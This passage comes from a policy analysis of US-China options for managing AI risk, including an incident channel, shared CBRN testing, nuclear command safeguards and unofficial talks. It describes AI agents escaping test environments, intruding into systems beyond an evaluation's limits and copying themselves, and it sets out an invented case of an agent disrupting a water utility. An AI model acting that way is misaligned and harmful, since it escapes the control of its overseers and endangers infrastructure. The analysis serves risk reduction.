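With seven raters, one person changing a score from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points, so the order of closely ranked topics means little. Kimmel also found the participants through personal contacts and referrals. The former officials had watched earlier talks with China fail, while the participants in unofficial talks presumably think such talks can succeed. Because the groups are biased in opposite directions, their agreement is more informative than either group's scores, but neither group can say what Beijing would accept.

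### How the incident channel could work

The two governments agreed to set up the incident channel in September 2026 but have published no rules for it. Researchers have proposed enough detail to show how it might work:

1. **An incident triggers a notice.** Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would include any sudden event in which an AI system endangers lives or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They would leave out slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate.
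2. **One government sends the notice.** On the American side, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body.
3. **The notice gives a few facts.** A policy proposal called *Incident reporting* lists a description of the model, the nature of the failure, whether anyone has contained it, the harm so far and the next steps.
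4. **Technical staff on the other side answer.** For China, Elmgren and Koh suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.
5. **The two sides review the incident.** Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings in which officials would consult after an incident and develop shared definitions.

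CAISI already has agreements with major American developers to test their models before release, so it would know whom to contact. The Cyberspace Administration has technical staff and is close to China's senior leaders. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they think political disputes are more likely to disrupt military contacts.

The trigger is harder to settle. One trigger in *Incident reporting* is the disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. An official could apply that quickly and without debate, but it would miss an agent that was quietly copying itself between computers. Elmgren and Koh's broader definition might catch that agent but leaves more room for argument. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, add that a definition should cover patterns of smaller incidents, and that a threshold is useful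 only if someone has the data to tell when an incident has crossed it.

Elmgren and Koh would make notices voluntary and impose no enforceable commitments. That avoids most of the R Street Institute's objection to signing agreements, because neither country would have to limit its own AI. But either government could also choose not to send a notice.

### An invented case

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes onto the internet and gets into the control system of a water utility in a Chinese city, and the pumps stop. This case is hypothetical, but in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

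By 3 a.m. Chinese investigators have traced the commands to rented servers in Virginia. Beijing identifies the servers in a notice to Washington and asks whether it knows of any American AI system that is out of control. The American duty officer confirms receipt within minutes and says the government does not know yet. A flat denial would be a mistake, because OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

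CAISI then calls the leading developers. At noon one of them finds the agent in its records and shuts it down. Washington tells Beijing which model it was, when it stopped and which stolen passwords to cancel. It also tells Beijing that no American official had ordered the intrusion. Chinese engineers can restart the pumps more safely, and Chinese leaders have a reason not to retaliate.

They might not believe the explanation, since a government that had sabotaged the utility on purpose could send the same message. Washington would be more convincing if it also sent server records that Chinese investigators could compare with their own, or if the company publicly admitted the failure. Elmgren and Koh would exclude attribution (who was responsible) to keep the channel factual, but in this case the most valuable fact is that no government was responsible. A sensible compromise would let each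 government use the channel to make statements about its own systems, but not to accuse the other.

If the agent were Chinese and the utility American, the operators should disconnect the affected equipment and run the pumps by hand without waiting for Beijing. A truthful Chinese reply would shorten the outage, and the United States would lose nothing by asking even if Beijing stayed silent. Chinese models can cause such problems too. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that went beyond the intended limits of a safety evaluation in the summer of 2026.

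### What the governments had not decided by November 2026

By mid-November the governments still had not announced the channel's staff, its threshold for an alert or the steps to take after one. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

It is also unclear whether the victim can start the exchange. Bessent described a channel through which each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. In the Hugging Face attack, however, the victim noticed the intrusion before the developer knew it was responsible, so a channel limited to such warnings would have carried no news of the attack for the first week.

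Private-sector involvement is another missing element, as Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, goes further and calls such a channel pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. That is too strong, because a victim's government can still send a question, as in the invented case. But unless companies have a legal duty to report, American officials would depend on a company's willingness to tell them about an embarrassing failure.

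Officials could work on these gaps before the next emergency. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends starting with "selective sharing", including discussions of incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Each side could use the published account of the Hugging Face attack to write the notice it would have sent. Comparing the notices might show, for example, that the Americans would send one on the first day while the Chinese would wait for proof of who was responsible.

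### The Moscow hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Supporters of the channel often cite the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its cables to a telegraph company's messenger. The Soviet ambassador, quoted in Lawfare, recalled that his staff "could only pray" the messenger would be quick. The hotline carried typed messages, which reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think.

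Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages on the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft toward it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the planes were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not take them for an attack on Egypt. An AI incident channel would need to carry the same kind of message. But leaders could still mislead each other on the hotline. When Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for help, even though Soviet troops had just killed the head of that government.

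The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, are a closer model. Their staff work around the clock and send short notices in fixed formats, mainly about missiles and arms control. Under the New START treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023. In 2013 they agreed to also use the centers for serious cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election.

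The centers also kept working after relations collapsed. In November 2024, Russia used them to warn the United States shortly before it fired a new ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The warning made American officers less likely to mistake the launch for a nuclear attack, though it did nothing to protect the city.

Two differences make the AI channel harder to run than the centers. Al-Sayed points out that the centers carry notices about governments' own actions, while private companies build and operate frontier models. Arms control treaties also required most of the notices, which kept staff in practice, whereas a voluntary AI channel might carry nothing for months. Elmgren and Koh therefore want regular exchanges outside emergencies. These would have to contain real information, because Chinese staff on the military hotline reportedly answered test calls but could not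 discuss anything sensitive.

China has accepted this kind of notice before. In 2009 it agreed with Russia to warn each other of ballistic missile launches, and in September 2024 it gave the United States some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. Those were planned events that Beijing controlled. Warning another country about an accident is harder, because it means admitting a failure.

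Godek and Elmgren model their proposed dialogue on the talks between American and Chinese officers on safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. China has skipped or canceled rounds of the maritime talks, so they are a precedent for dialogue that resumes after interruptions rather than dialogue that continues through a crisis.

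### Shared methods for testing CBRN risk

Testing whether models can help people make weapons was among the leading topics in Kimmel's survey. A shared method would help because two laboratories can both call a model safe and mean different things. One may count how often its model refuses dangerous questions, while the other may test whether its model helps novices finish a harmless task that resembles weapons work.

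Suppose 10 out of 50 novices complete the task with only the internet, and 20 out of 50 do so when they can also use the model. The model has doubled the success rate, from 20% to 40%. A laboratory that reported only that the model refuses 95% of direct questions about weapons would miss this increase.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer notes that tests in both countries are at an early stage and mostly lack a common standard. Models also change after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities. An agreed method would therefore have to specify when developers should repeat a test.

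Sheehan suggested two related subjects at Brookings in October: how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and how to build closed test environments that models can't get out of. Models from both countries have reportedly escaped such environments, so the answers could help engineers on both sides.

The United States would gain little if Beijing learned the methods but never required Chinese companies to use them. But Washington could check open-weight models itself, since CAISI can download and test them, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025. It cannot do this with models that Chinese companies keep private.

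### Fixing open-source software

The other topic the former officials consider feasible is using AI to repair open-source code. It is attractive because anyone can inspect a published repair to see whether it works. Kimmel suggests that the governments might issue a statement of principles on this, though he says the work would require close cooperation.

Until a repair is public, anyone who knows about the flaw can use it to break into systems that have it, and intelligence agencies in both countries have a motive to keep some flaws secret. The governments could agree to support the volunteers who maintain important programs, and let people report flaws to those volunteers instead of to a foreign state. Even if Chinese agencies kept the best discoveries for themselves, American users would benefit from every repair that others published.

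### Action against non-state misuse

Both governments already have a legal duty to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. In 2004 the United States and China voted for a UN Security Council resolution that requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to acquire such weapons. To apply this duty to AI, the two countries could cooperate on screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences and protecting the weights of private models, and could warn each other if such a model is stolen.

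The two governments disagree about who counts as a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorist lists, while China still treats the group as a serious threat. If Beijing asked for the chat records of Uyghur activists abroad in the name of AI safety, Washington would have to refuse. An understanding that covered specific conduct, such as trying to obtain a pathogen, would be safer than a list of groups.

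Hacking is a less promising area than biology because criminals and state hackers can be the same people. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals over a system in which private contractors allegedly broke into computers, sometimes on the orders of Chinese security agencies and sometimes on their own initiative. An American warning about such a group could reach the officials who hired it. That conflict of interest is much less likely with a terrorist plan to start an epidemic.

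### Human control of nuclear and military decisions

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons passes Senator Banks's test because the United States would follow it anyway. The Shenzhen understanding on major military operations may not pass. If the American armed forces interpreted it strictly and the Chinese forces did not, American weapons might have to wait for a human decision while Chinese weapons fired immediately.

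Before the September summit, American and Chinese security experts proposed additions focused on the most dangerous cases. These include putting nuclear systems off limits and keeping humans in control of consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) explains that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders could have only minutes to judge who was behind it.

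Al-Sayed explains that this could escalate because some command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an intrusion aimed at conventional forces can look like preparation for a nuclear strike. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review also leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

A promise to keep AI agents out of those networks would be very hard to check. But the United States has good reason to keep its own autonomous agents away from Chinese nuclear systems, whatever China does, because an accident there could start a war. Giving up all spying on those systems would be a much bigger sacrifice, so a limit on autonomous agents is the more realistic promise.

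Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on the Lima statement with an official dialogue on military uses of AI. Officers could use the dialogue to explain what "human involvement" means in practice. But Beijing has often suspended military contacts over Taiwan, so such a dialogue would be less dependable than a civilian one.

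### Unofficial talks

Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, which counted 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. Not all are specifically between Americans and Chinese. One of the oldest is between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and Brookings, which have worked together on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

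The best evidence that unofficial talks produce results comes from military contacts. After Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used unofficial meetings to try out ideas about the level and topics of renewed contact. They then took those ideas into official negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks in 2023. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, described this in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Her account is credible because she worked in the government that used the results.

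Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who takes part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that the Lima statement was possible only because of years of quiet dialogue. The talks may well have prepared the wording and reassured Chinese officials. But the United States had already adopted the same position in 2022, and the presidents might have agreed without the talks.

Unofficial talks have also produced public statements and detailed plans. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Karson Elmgren helped write both the channel design and the plan for a standing dialogue. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, he was also one of the three Americans who traveled to China in April 2026 to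 discuss loss of control. The governments agreed on a channel five months later, though there is no public evidence that the trip or the plans influenced them.

Scott Kennedy of the Washington think tank CSIS, who runs unofficial talks, told NPR that they can gain time and lay groundwork but cannot make up for a lack of political leadership. Chan likewise thinks that official talks matter because they show that China's leaders have given permission to engage. Some critics worry about leaks, and the request in Singapore for access to Mythos shows that some Chinese participants do seek technology. Participants also have a reason to praise meetings they have worked on for years.

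The lack of official authority also has advantages. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, says participants can speak more candidly because they do not have to reach a public consensus. Sandia National Laboratories recommends bringing in more scientists and technical experts, who could find out whether a proposal works before diplomats commit to it. These experts would need the same limits as official delegates on what they can reveal.

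### A joint slowdown and the other options compared

The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to use official talks to explore slowing frontier development together. If loss of control is close, a joint slowdown could reduce the danger more than any of the narrower measures, but it would also require the most from both governments. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the October meeting at Brookings that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

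The shrinking American lead complicates a slowdown further. The state-owned China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% early in the year. A smaller gap might make a slowdown more acceptable to Beijing, because China would not be locking itself into a distant second place. But it would also let a country that cheated take the lead sooner.

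Neither president has endorsed slowing AI development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control and for coordination on safety, which need not involve slowing down.

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence about leaks, bargaining and verification.

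| Option | Main benefit | Leakage risk | Need for verification | Exposure to linkage | Does it work if Beijing acts in bad faith? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | low, if notices leave out unfixed flaws | low to send a notice, higher to believe one | medium | partly: warnings may not come, but the US gives up nothing |
| Shared CBRN testing methods | fewer models that help make weapons | low for general methods, high for test questions | low for open-weight models, high for private ones | medium | partly: the US can test open-weight models itself |
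| Repair of open-source software | fewer flaws for any attacker to use | medium until the repair is public | low | low | mostly: published repairs still help |
| Action against non-state misuse | fewer routes to weapons and stolen models | medium, because warnings can reveal sources | medium | medium | partly: better for biology than for hacking |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | less risk of an accidental nuclear war | very low | high, but the US would keep its own rule anyway | low | partly: the American half still holds |
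| Human control of other military decisions | less risk of accidental escalation | low | very high | medium | no, if the US accepts limits that China ignores |
| Unofficial talks | early warning of what each side might accept | low to medium, depending on who attends | none | low | partly: Americans still learn what Beijing wants |
| Joint slowdown | more time to make powerful AI safe | medium to high, because of inspections | very high | very high | no |

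Supporters of talks who want to exclude chips can point to at least one apparent success. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip controls stayed out of the September 20 talks, even though the same delegations were negotiating over trade.

Beijing could still demand a concession in return for taking part, as it has with other channels. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to want the channel about equally. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, which is some sign that Beijing does want it. If Beijing asked for chips anyway, Washington could decline and keep its own duty officers in place. If China's pumps then stopped and an American agent was in the control system, Beijing would have to decide whether to call.
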